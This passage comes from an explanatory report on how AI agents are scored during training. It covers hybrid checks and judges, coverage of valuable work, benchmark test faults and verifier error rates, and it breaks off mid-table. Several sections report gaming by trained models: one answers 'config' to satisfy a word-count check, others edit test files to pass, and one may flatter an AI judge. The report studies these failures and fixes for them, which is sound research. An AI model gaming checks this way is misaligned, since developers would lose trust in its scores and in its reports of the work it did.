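DeepSeek also avoids mixing all its rewards in one training run. It trains separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, each with its own tasks and reward signals, and then combines them by *on-policy distillation*. A single student model makes its own attempts and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for each next token. The objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{student}} \parallel \pi_i)$$

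where $\pi_i$ is one specialist, $w_i$ is its weight and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the specialist's. More than ten specialists teach the final model. This stage replaced the mixed reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-V3.2, and DeepSeek says it avoids the loss of performance that mixed training often causes. One practical benefit is that nobody has to decide how many points from a judge are worth one passed test in another field.

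Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a similar approach. It applies reinforcement learning to general, agentic and coding work at several levels of reasoning effort, producing nine specialists, one for each combination of field and effort. The training includes an "agentic" generative reward model, and it too ends with distillation from several teachers.

Other companies divide a single task between scorers. Xiaomi does this for MiMo's office work, and Zhipu's layout check for GLM-5's slides doesn't assess their argument, which is left to some other scorer. None of these companies relies on one kind of reward for everything. That is reasonable evidence that checks and judges are both useful in practice, but a company's final training recipe doesn't show how much each part contributed.

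### Testing the reward before using it

A hybrid reward is software, so it can have bugs. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) proposes testing it like other software before training any agent on it. In the paper's example, a weekly report gives a completion rate of 92% when the source data give 78%. A program that only checks whether the file exists will pass the report, and a judge may pass it because it looks professional.

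The system, from Huawei, builds a separate reward for each task:

1. Three language models list what a good result needs, before they see any attempt. They then look at three initial attempts and revise their lists, and another call merges them.
2. Each requirement becomes either a *testcase*, which an attempt passes or fails, or a *rubric*, which it meets fully, partly or not at all. The system links each one to a procedure that it can run again. This may be code, such as recalculating the completion rate, or a model's judgment of specific evidence.
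3. Every verdict comes with a receipt, such as "expected 78%, observed 92%: fail". The receipt also distinguishes a real failure from missing evidence and from a check that crashed.
4. The system attacks its own reward with three types of example: good work that should pass, work with a deliberate error, and near misses. Other language models label these examples without seeing the reward.
5. It repairs the checks that gave the wrong verdict, then freezes the reward while the agent works.

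The rule for accepting a repair comes from regression testing, in which programmers rerun old tests after every change. Let $G$ be the examples on which the current reward agrees with the labels, and $F$ the new examples that it gets wrong. Let $G'$ be the examples on which the repaired version agrees, and $U'$ those on which it can't reach a verdict. The repair must satisfy

$$G \subseteq G' \qquad F \cap G' \neq \varnothing \qquad U' = \varnothing$$

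A repair to the reward must keep every earlier success, fix at least one failure and leave nothing undecided. For example, the system would discard a repair for the completion rate if it made the reward accept a previously rejected report for the wrong week.

This rule guarantees that once the reward gets an example right, later versions will too, but it doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the rule preserves wrong labels as firmly as correct ones, and they did not measure the labels' accuracy. The rule is also very strict, because a single example that no version can decide blocks all later repairs.

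Freezing the reward makes progress easier to interpret. If the score rises under a fixed reward, the output has improved by that standard. Reward Engine allows changes only between rounds, whereas DR Tulu revised its rubrics at every training step. Waiting until the end of a round gives an agent longer to exploit any flaw that testing missed. Reward Engine's developers accept that a fixed reward can still be a poor measure of quality.

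The evaluation used two collections of office-style tasks. In each round, the agent made one ordinary attempt, one revision guided by the reward, and one attempt guided by separate suggestions. A panel of models read the results and receipts and ranked the three attempts. Another candidate could replace the ordinary attempt only if the panel ranked it higher and it failed no check that the ordinary attempt had passed, so the checks could veto the panel's choice.

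| Result | WorkBuddy Bench Office | Claw-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 104 |
| Average score, ordinary attempt | 81.1 | 89.4 |
| Average score, selected attempt | 82.2 | 91.5 |
| Passed all three runs, ordinary | 45.0% | 78.4% |
| Passed all three runs, selected | 54.0% | 83.7% |
| Pairs that the reward did not rank in reverse | 82.3% | 80.5% |

The gain in average score is clear on Claw-Eval, but the 95% confidence interval on WorkBuddy includes zero, running from −1.6 to +4.0. Always choosing the revision produced more consistent results than the panel's selection, at 56.0% and 87.5%, but a lower average score. The agreement figures in the last row are on the high side because ties count as agreement and the reward's builders may have seen some of the attempts.

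Better evidence comes from comparing the panel's choice with a random choice among the same candidates, since this removes the benefit of generating more attempts. The panel's choice scored 1.8 points higher on WorkBuddy and 2.4 points higher on Claw-Eval, which was 26% and 39% of the possible improvement. This supports using tested rewards to select finished work. The agent's weights never changed, so the experiment doesn't show how the reward would perform in reinforcement learning, where an agent has thousands of chances to find the reward's weaknesses. Reinforcement learning would also require reducing the list of verdicts to a single number, using one of the formulas above or a similar one.

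### Two sets of faults

Critics object that a hybrid has the faults of both scorers and is harder to debug than either. Masud and colleagues list the problems that combining rewards adds in software tasks: the signals have different scales, the result is sensitive to their weights, and the objectives can conflict.

A calculation supports part of this objection. Suppose a check wrongly accepts 5% of failures and wrongly rejects 5% of successes, a judge makes each error 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. Requiring approval from both accepts only 0.5% of failures but rejects 14.5% of successes. Requiring approval from either one accepts 14.5% of failures but rejects only 0.5% of successes. A developer can choose which error to reduce, but simple voting can't reduce both. Real errors may also coincide, for instance when an ambiguous instruction misleads both the programmer and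 the judge.

Debugging is also harder, because the total reward doesn't show which component changed. With weights of 0.8 on the check and 0.2 on the judge, the average reward rises by 0.10 if the success rate rises by 12.5 percentage points. It rises by the same amount if the success rate stays flat and the judge's average score goes from 0.4 to 0.9, perhaps because the agent has learned to flatter the judge.

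Supporters reply that developers should record each part of the reward separately. Reward Engine's receipts do this for individual criteria. AgentTune stops the training run when a reward function fails, rather than recording a zero, because Lyngkhoi and colleagues consider training on a dead signal worse than a crash. Separate records don't remove faults, but they let developers see which scorer caused a change.

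Using two scorers can also expose errors that would go unnoticed with one. In the invoice example, the check failed two attempts that the judge scored highly. One was a persuasive failure, and the other was correct work in an unexpected format. Each scorer was wrong about one attempt, and a developer using only that scorer would have had no sign of the error. When the scores disagree, the developer knows which attempts to read and can learn from them whether to fix the check or the judge's instructions.

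## How much of useful work a program can check

There are two ways to measure how much work a program can check, so two developers can disagree about the amount and both be right. *Task coverage* is the share of work for which someone can write a usable check. *Value coverage* is the share of that work's value that the check measures. A litigation memo falls outside task coverage because it has no usable check. A bug fix can be checked with tests, but its value coverage is incomplete because passing tests don't show whether the next programmer will understand the code.

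Let $w_i$ be the worth of task $i$, and $v_i$ the share of that worth that its check measures, with $v_i = 0$ if it has no check. Then

$$T = \frac{\sum_{v_i > 0} w_i}{\sum_i w_i} \qquad V = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{v_i > 0} w_i} \qquad T \times V = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $T$ is task coverage and $V$ is value coverage. Suppose a company gives an agent three equally valuable jobs: fixing bugs, entering invoices and writing board memos. If the checks measure half the worth of a bug fix, 90% of the worth of an invoice entry and none of a memo's, then $T$ is 67%, $V$ is 70%, and the checks measure 47% of the worth of all the work. (The numbers are invented, and real value rarely adds up so neatly.)

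A developer can easily make more tasks checkable by accepting worse checks, such as testing only whether a memo exists and has five pages. A claim that most work is checkable therefore means little without some estimate of what the checks measure.

### Which tasks have a usable check

The best figures for how many tasks a program can check are indirect. In ThinkingBox, 477 of the 507 office tasks need no judge, and in Prime Intellect's collection at most about three quarters of the tasks need none. But people built these collections with programmatic checks in mind. One founder told Barber and Denain that office tasks would grow quickly because AI labs "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Existing training tasks mostly reflect what developers could score, so they probably overstate the share of ordinary work that a program can check.

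Freelance projects that clients paid for are a better sample of useful work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gave agents these projects, and people judged whether each result was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

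The rise shows that agents can improve quickly at work that people judge, though programs might be able to score some of these projects too. The scores don't show what the models trained on, so supporters of checks could attribute the rise to skills learned on checkable tasks, while supporters of judges could attribute it to judged rewards.

### Code that passes its tests

Value coverage is easiest to measure in software, because software has both automatic tests and an established human standard. Someone who wants to change an open-source project submits a *pull request*, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it.

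METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, compared the two standards twice. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects, which had taken people 1.3 hours on average. It passed the hidden tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests and found none that a maintainer could merge without further work. They recorded these problems:

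| Problem | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Agent's own tests inadequate | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or wrong | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was a good sign that the main function worked, but made little difference to the other problems. Four attempts is a very small sample, but one would expect this result if the tests covered only the first row.

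The attempts that passed the tests were still useful. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to finish one, about a third of the time the original work took, so by that rough measure they were two thirds done.

The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), was larger and used real maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, without being told which submissions came from AI. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues scored by tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%.

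After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, and maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. METR also estimated the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant acceptance by the maintainers, although the benchmark's narrow range of task lengths makes such estimates unstable.

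Style accounts for only part of the 24-point gap. Maintainers rejected some changes because the code didn't solve the problem or broke something else, and better tests could have caught some of those. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made their standard more lenient than usual. Each agent had only one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, so the gap could be quite different for current models.

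### Writing the maintainer's standard into the check

If a check measures only half of what matters, one response is to write a better one. The coding company Cognition tried this with a benchmark that grades whether a maintainer would merge a change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, divide that decision into parts:

| What the maintainer wants | How FrontierCode checks it | Scorer |
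|---|---|---|
| The change solves the problem | Hidden tests, which a model may adapt to different function names or error wording | Code, sometimes with a model's help |
| It breaks nothing and follows the formatting rules | The project's own build and style commands | Code |
| The agent's tests would catch the bug | The tests must fail on the original, broken code | Code |
| It changes only what it needs to | Limits on files and lines, sometimes with a model's reading of the change | Mostly code |
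| It is readable and well designed | A model compares the change with written criteria | Judge |

A program can at least partly check most of these rows, including inadequate tests and bad formatting, two of the most common problems in METR's first study. Value coverage is therefore low partly because the only tests used were those that came with the project.

The last row is harder to check. In one task, the agent has to send every warning in a program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output is the same either way, so testing it can't reveal the fault. But if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its messages, the remaining lines will still go to the error stream. The maintainer made this a *blocker*, a fault that sets the whole score to zero. A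 change with no blockers earns a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has 43% more blockers and puts more weight on thoroughness. If the instructions mention a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related function, the agent has to fix both. Code may be able to check this, but only after someone has noticed the second bug. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5%, and the open model Kimi K3's fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. Anthropic later reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Cognition also made the tasks larger, so these drops don't isolate the effect of the stricter criteria.

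This kind of coverage is expensive. More than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task. At $2,000 a task, the top of the usual price range that Barber and Denain found, a maintainer would earn less than $50 an hour. Cognition found so many subtle problems, even in code that the projects had accepted, that its reference solution differs from the original in 80% of the tasks.

### What happens to the part that goes unchecked

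Training an agent on a narrow check can make the rest of its work worse, as Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) show in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. They studied requests that include a condition a program can test, such as "explain what this function does" with the rule that no word may appear more than five times. The program tests whether the response follows the rule but does not test the explanation.

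They trained five small model configurations, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with GRPO on about 95,000 such prompts, using the share of conditions met as the reward. The average rate of meeting the conditions on IFBench, a test of this skill, rose from 27.0% to 44.9%. But the average quality of the answers, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. When asked to explain the function, one trained model answered only "config", which passes the check because it repeats nothing.

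A judge's ratings of quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where training turned a failure into a pass. They also fell by 1.26 points on prompts the model had already passed, so the decline didn't come only from meeting harder conditions. Even readers who don't trust the judge's fine distinctions can see that "config" doesn't explain anything.

Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to a missing term. For a request $x$, conditions $c$ and a response $y$, Bayes' rule gives

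$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid y, x) \; p(y \mid x)$$

The first factor is the probability that the response meets the conditions, which the program measures. The second is how likely the response is as an answer to the request alone, which the reward leaves out. Adding a bonus for responses that the original model finds likely, to account for the second factor, also failed. The smallest model learned to repeat predictable phrases, its answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

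Their correction, CALIF, rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the original model answers each prompt once with the conditions and once without. The average log-probability per token of these answers, given the request alone, sets a lower limit $\ell_0$ and an upper limit $\ell_1$. A new response with log-probability $\ell$ and check score $r_c$ then earns

$$r = \begin{cases} r_c & \ell < \ell_0 \\ r_c + 0.1 & \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r_c > 0 \\ 0 & \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

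A response in the range that meets none of the conditions gets no reward. The response "Config" falls below the range and doesn't get the bonus, while endless repetition falls above it and loses all reward. With CALIF, the models met 34.6% of the conditions, and average quality was 4.59, slightly better than before training. The correction preserved quality but removed more than half of the gain in conditions met.

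Yoon and colleagues also tried giving the same 0.1 bonus to responses that met at least one condition and that a judge scored above its own average. The judge was either the original model or the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B:

| Source of the bonus | Tülu 3 8B: conditions met | Tülu 3 8B: quality | Qwen3-4B: conditions met | Qwen3-4B: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIF | 29.8% | 5.23 | 43.3% | 4.95 |
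| Original model as judge | 28.1% | 4.64 | 39.3% | 5.23 |
| Larger model as judge | 26.9% | 5.43 | 41.0% | 5.32 |

CALIF did best on 10 of 11 measures for Tülu and 7 of 11 for Qwen3-4B, including other instruction-following tests. Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering in these runs. CALIF also needs no judge during training, but three of the four judge runs produced better answers by the quality rating. That advantage may be inflated, because the judges in training used the same instructions as the judge in the evaluation. CALIF also assumes the original model already answers the request well, so it is better suited to preserving quality than to raising it.

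In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) found similar damage in bug fixing. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 22,000 faulty programs and told it to correct the code without rewriting everything. With tests as the only reward, the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch anyway. A program can measure this without a judge by counting the tokens that changed.

VARL trains a second network to tell human fixes from the model's, and multiplies the test result by that network's estimate of how likely it is that a person wrote the fix. This raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as training with tests alone, and kept edits close to the size of human ones. In an arithmetic task where the model could cheat by editing the test file, it cheated in over 96% of attempts with ordinary training and about 1% with VARL, even though a tenth of the example solutions cheated. But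 VARL needs many examples of good work, and it favours solutions that resemble them even when an unusual one would be better.

### Does the skill carry over?

The share of work a program can check would matter less if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to other work, but few experiments test this directly. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) observes that most open work trains agents in one field, typically code or mathematics, and that the reported gains are in that same field. Agent World Model's agents improved on outside benchmarks, but those benchmarks tested tool use, not open-ended work. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks don't transfer as well to other abilities.

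Damani and colleagues tested their models on the same kinds of task used in training, so their results don't settle the matter either. Even their story-writing experiment used a language model to compare stories during training. The resulting model won more comparisons against human stories, but over half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) reports that its search agents also got better at writing research reports, but the training reward included rubrics.

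*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) is the most direct test, because it varies the training prompts and the kind of reward separately. Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics with verifiable rewards. But gains on open-ended requests required a reward model, and with a verifier they levelled off regardless of the prompts. The experiments used single answers from small models, so the skills an agent learns, such as planning or recovering from errors, might transfer more.

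There is also a problem with the measurement, because language models judged the open-ended answers. The change in a judge's score has two parts:

$$\Delta S = \Delta Q + \Delta B$$

where $\Delta Q$ is the change in real quality and $\Delta B$ is the change in whatever else the judge happens to like, such as length or a confident tone. Training on a reward model can increase both. Training on a program puts no direct pressure on $B$, so a comparison between the two may favour the reward model even if real quality improves equally. *Where and What to Reward?* found the same pattern with several judges, which helps, but judges may share tastes. Its result for mathematics and code is safer, since answer keys and tests don't have tastes.

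By the same reasoning, a gain is more convincing when no judge took part in training. Yoon and colleagues tested their models on three instruction-following benchmarks with rubrics that cover an answer's content as well as its form. Models trained only on the program's score beat the originals in 14 of 45 comparisons. CALIF, which also used no judge, beat them in 40. Those gains are hard to explain as learned flattery. They suggest that training on checkable conditions can improve work the program doesn't measure, at least on closely related tasks, if the reward also stops the model from making the rest of the answer worse to meet those conditions.

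## How often checks and judges give the wrong verdict

Checks and judges can both be wrong, even about the part of the work they measure. The usual way to compare them is to treat a careful human verdict as correct and measure the false positive rate, $\alpha$, which is the share of failed attempts they accept, and the false negative rate, $\beta$, which is the share of successful attempts they reject.

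Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement that Zhang and colleagues used to test Veritas, depends on both rates and on how often the agent succeeds. If a share $s$ of attempts really succeed, the scorer accepts a share $q = s(1-\beta) + (1-s)\alpha$ of them. The observed agreement $p_o$ and the chance agreement $p_e$ in the formula for kappa are then

$$p_o = s(1-\beta) + (1-s)(1-\alpha) \qquad p_e = sq + (1-s)(1-q)$$

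Suppose a scorer wrongly accepts 10% of failed attempts and wrongly rejects 10% of successful ones. If half of the attempts succeed, the scorer agrees with people 90% of the time and kappa is 0.8. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, agreement is still 90%, but kappa falls to 0.59. Half of the attempts the scorer accepts are now failures, so an agent learning a hard task would get half its rewards for failing.

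### Tests that reject good code

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 software problems and keeping 500. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports, the company later audited 138 of these, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

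| Fault | Share of the 138 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require one particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentions. A fix that uses another name crashes them. |
| The tests require extra work | 18.8% | The original change fixed three bugs. The task describes one of them, but the tests cover all three. |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

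OpenAI's 59.4% applies only to the problems it chose, which were ones a good model often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5 to 10%.

These figures are shares of faulty tasks, not false-negative rates, because an agent can still pass a faulty test by guessing or remembering the right name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

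OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that engineers judged 249 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, while a more conservative review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. Some tests let incomplete fixes pass. This was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review.

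Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, estimated error rates for individual attempts. It drew 30 tasks from each benchmark and had 10 model configurations try each task three times. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* gives the results:

| Benchmark | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% |
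| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |

According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's checks are written by hand to test what a program does rather than how its author built it. This may explain the difference. But a language model, not a person, decided which solutions were correct, and Datacurve had an interest in the result.

### Web and desktop tasks with several right answers

Tasks on websites and desktops are often hard to check because several answers or final states are acceptable. One task in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated shopping, forum, map and code-hosting sites, is to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives the stored answer as 63 minutes. A program that only looked for the string "63" would reject "an hour and three minutes" and accept "somewhere between 63 and 90 minutes".

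*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the failed attempts of GPT-5.5 agents on a 165-task version of the benchmark. Across four configurations, the official check had rejected between 15.5% and 24.6% of the attempts that people judged successful. Some answers had the right meaning but the wrong format. In other cases, the agent changed the site correctly but the check did not detect the change, or the agent reached a valid result but ended the attempt in a way the check did not accept.

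The errors were also uneven enough to distort a comparison. When one agent could take 25 steps instead of 15, its official score fell from 29.7% to 26.1%. After humans corrected the errors, the two scores were almost the same, at 35.2% and 34.5%.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks. Two language models labelled all 150, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every case where the models disagreed.

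| Benchmark | Failures audited | Correct work rejected | Task was broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena (business records) | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench (live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 150 | 16 (10.7%) | 7 (4.7%) |

One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. WorkArena had no wrong verdicts in the sample. It checks specific records and fields, much like the check on Ana's refund. But a sample of 24 attempts could easily miss a modest error rate.

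The 10.7% is a share of recorded failures, so the false-negative rate may be much higher. If the checks pass 20% of attempts, all correctly, they wrongly reject another 8.6% of attempts, which is 30% of all successes. If they passed 50%, the same 10.7% would mean they reject about 10% of successes.

Neither audit examined attempts that the checks had passed, so neither measured how often the checks accept bad work.

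### Repairing the checks

*WebChoreArena* (2025) reviewed 229 WebArena tasks to estimate the highest score an agent could reach, and found faults in 134. In 75 of these, the instructions or stored answer were wrong or ambiguous, and in the other 59 the evaluation was faulty.

Several teams have since repaired the benchmark. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on an agent that operates computers, describes correcting quantities, prices and names, fixing spelling mistakes in the instructions, and replacing specific web domains with placeholders. Its revised grading allows harmless variations where the original required an exact match. It also penalises wrong answers that used to pass because they contained the required words.

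*Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), another paper on web agents, notes that El Hattami and colleagues re-audited WebArena task by task in 2025. According to Dong and colleagues, the repaired matching accounts for an answer's type and converts equivalent answers to a common form before comparing them.

Better matching can handle different spellings of the same fact, but it doesn't help when a task, such as booking "a convenient flight", has several acceptable outcomes. The developer then has to make the check accept every valid outcome or rewrite the task so that only one is valid. Yao and colleagues rewrote the tasks for τ-bench. Rewriting makes the check more accurate, but it also makes the task less like an ordinary request.

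### The Universal Verifier

Judges of computer-use agents have often accepted failed attempts as successes. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this with the Universal Verifier, a judge that reads an agent's actions, screenshots and final answer.

Their first principle concerns the rubric, which a model writes from the task alone because a model that has already seen the attempt tends to invent criteria that fit the attempt. The criteria must not add requirements that the user never stated or penalise one mistake several times. Some criteria are conditional. If the user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones, the judge drops whichever criterion does not apply. Better rubrics accounted for about half of the improvement in kappa.

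The judge also scores the agent's conduct and the outcome separately. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login wall can earn full marks for conduct, but the outcome is still a failure because the user has no product. This depends on another of the principles, which is to distinguish obstacles outside the agent's control from avoidable mistakes such as choosing the wrong product or inventing information.

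Under the last principle, which concerns evidence, the system rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion. It then examines the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, so it is less likely to miss the decisive one. In a further pass, it looks for things nobody requested, such as a warranty added to the basket.

To test the design, Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench, which has 246 attempts with human labels. Their own annotators labelled 140, and annotators working through the company Browserbase labelled 106. The table compares verdicts on the outcome with those of two earlier judges, WebVoyager's and WebJudge:

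| Judge | Model | False positives, 140 attempts | False negatives | κ | False positives, 106 attempts | False negatives | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
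| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

Rosset and colleagues summarise this as a fall in the false positive rate from over 30% to between 1% and 8%. Part of the fall comes from using a newer model. Switching WebVoyager's judge to GPT-5.2 cut its false positive rate on the first set from 45% to 10%, though it also rejected far more successes. With the same model, the Universal Verifier made fewer errors of both kinds on that set. On the second set, it accepted far fewer failures than WebVoyager's judge but rejected more successes.

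The second set is the fairer test, because the team had used the first to develop the verifier. But the published rates imply that only about 18 of the 106 attempts in this set succeeded, so each success the verifier wrongly rejects adds five or six points to the false-negative rate. Because most attempts failed, a false-positive rate of 8% means about a third of the attempts the verifier accepted were failures.

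People disagree about these attempts too. Kappa between the Browserbase annotators was 0.53 to 0.57, about the same as between the verifier and their combined labels. After reading the verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on the outcome, nearly all from success to failure. They may have noticed mistakes they had missed, or a confident explanation may have persuaded them. Rosset and colleagues also re-examined 30 attempts that annotators for another benchmark, AgentRewardBench, had labelled as successes, and considered 8 to be failures.

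A judge this good is also a large program, though developers can reuse it on new tasks. This one has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts, which one expert refined over 32 experiments in three weeks. An AI agent that started with the code and blank prompts reached about 70% of the quality of the expert's version in roughly a day.

### Generated checks and judges on the same attempts

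The most direct comparison of a judge with model-written checks is by Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, subtitled *Verification as Agentic Exploration*, from Google and the University of Hong Kong. One scorer was a vision-language judge that saw the instruction and the final screenshot. Another was a checking program that a model wrote for each task and ran on the machine after the attempt. The third was VeriCUA itself, which works in this order:

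1. It looks around the machine to find the relevant applications, folders and databases.
2. It writes a rubric from the instruction and what it has found.
3. It chooses a way to check each requirement, such as taking a screenshot, reading a file or querying a database, and uses each result to decide what to inspect next.
4. Fixed rules combine the findings. The agent's own statement that it finished never counts as proof, and if the evidence doesn't settle a requirement, VeriCUA can decline to give a verdict.

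All three used Gemini 3 Flash. The false-negative rates below are 100% minus the published recall, and kappa is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Environment | Scorer | False positives | False negatives | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Vision judge | 15.4% | 30.3% | 0.56 |
| | Generated check | 16.9% | 15.2% | 0.65 |
| | VeriCUA | 7.7% | 12.1% | 0.81 |
| OSWorld | Vision judge | 27.9% | 25.0% | 0.47 |
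| | Generated check | 25.9% | 21.9% | 0.52 |
| | VeriCUA | 13.9% | 28.7% | 0.58 |
| ScienceBoard | Vision judge | 24.8% | 40.0% | 0.31 |
| | Generated check | 21.7% | 27.5% | 0.44 |
| | VeriCUA | 5.4% | 40.0% | 0.59 |

(For the generated check on AndroidWorld, the other published figures imply 19.5% false positives, not 16.9%. The order of the three scorers doesn't change.)

The generated check recognised more successes than the judge but accepted about as many failures, so using code didn't by itself prevent false positives. On ScienceBoard, which uses specialist scientific software, the generated scripts sometimes checked the wrong place for the result because the model had written them without inspecting the application.

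VeriCUA's advantage comes from reading stored data as well as the screen. In one AndroidWorld task, an agent was supposed to record one video but recorded three. The judge and the generated check both passed the attempt, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store. When VeriCUA could inspect only the screen, it reached a verdict on 45% of AndroidWorld attempts. Letting it use code as well raised this to 82% without adding any false positives.

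It gave no verdict on 18% to 30% of attempts, depending on the environment, and the table counts these as failures. This lowers false positives but raises false negatives. During training, a developer could leave such attempts out of the group, as Paniego did with rendering timeouts.

The vision judge in this comparison was weak. On OSReward, a set of 1,019 recordings with human labels, a single call to Claude Opus 4.8 was right 89.7% of the time, compared with 87.2% for VeriCUA with the smaller Gemini model. On the 284 hardest recordings, VeriCUA scored 70.4% and Opus 69.7%. So when both have only a recording to examine, a stronger model can make up for much of its lack of exploration.

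### Learning what to inspect

A different system from the same month is also called VeriCUA. In *VeriCUA: Learning Proactive Verification for Reliable GUI Agent Rewards*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) train a small judge to decide what to inspect and when to stop. A second model, which they leave unchanged, operates the software and reports what it finds.

The judge's own reward depends on whether its verdict matches the benchmark's check:

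| Verdict | Without inspecting | After inspecting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |

An undecided verdict gets a reward of −1.0. If the judge has a probability $p$ of being right from the recording alone, stopping without inspection earns $1.7p - 0.7$ on average. If inspection would raise that probability to $q$, inspecting earns $q - 0.3$ on average. When inspection guarantees a correct verdict ($q = 1$), it earns more than stopping if $p$ is below about 82%.

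Without this training, judges ranging from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4 agreed with the checks on 68 to 70% of attempts, averaged over three benchmarks. The trained 4-billion-parameter judge agreed on 74.1%. On OSWorld alone, it agreed on 82.0%, or 74.1% when it could not inspect anything.

The remaining errors were mostly false positives. While the trained judge was supplying rewards to an agent, it agreed with the checks on 81.4% of attempts, and its false-negative rate was only 4.6%. Even after subtracting unresolved verdicts, at least 13% of all attempts earned a reward although the check had failed them.

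*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of inspection by testing the same models as judges with and without tools. The benchmark has 516 attempts at searching the web, managing files and databases, and using office software. It reports F1, which balances the share of accepted attempts that are correct against the share of correct attempts that the judge accepts.

| Judge | Without tools | With tools |
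|---|---|---|
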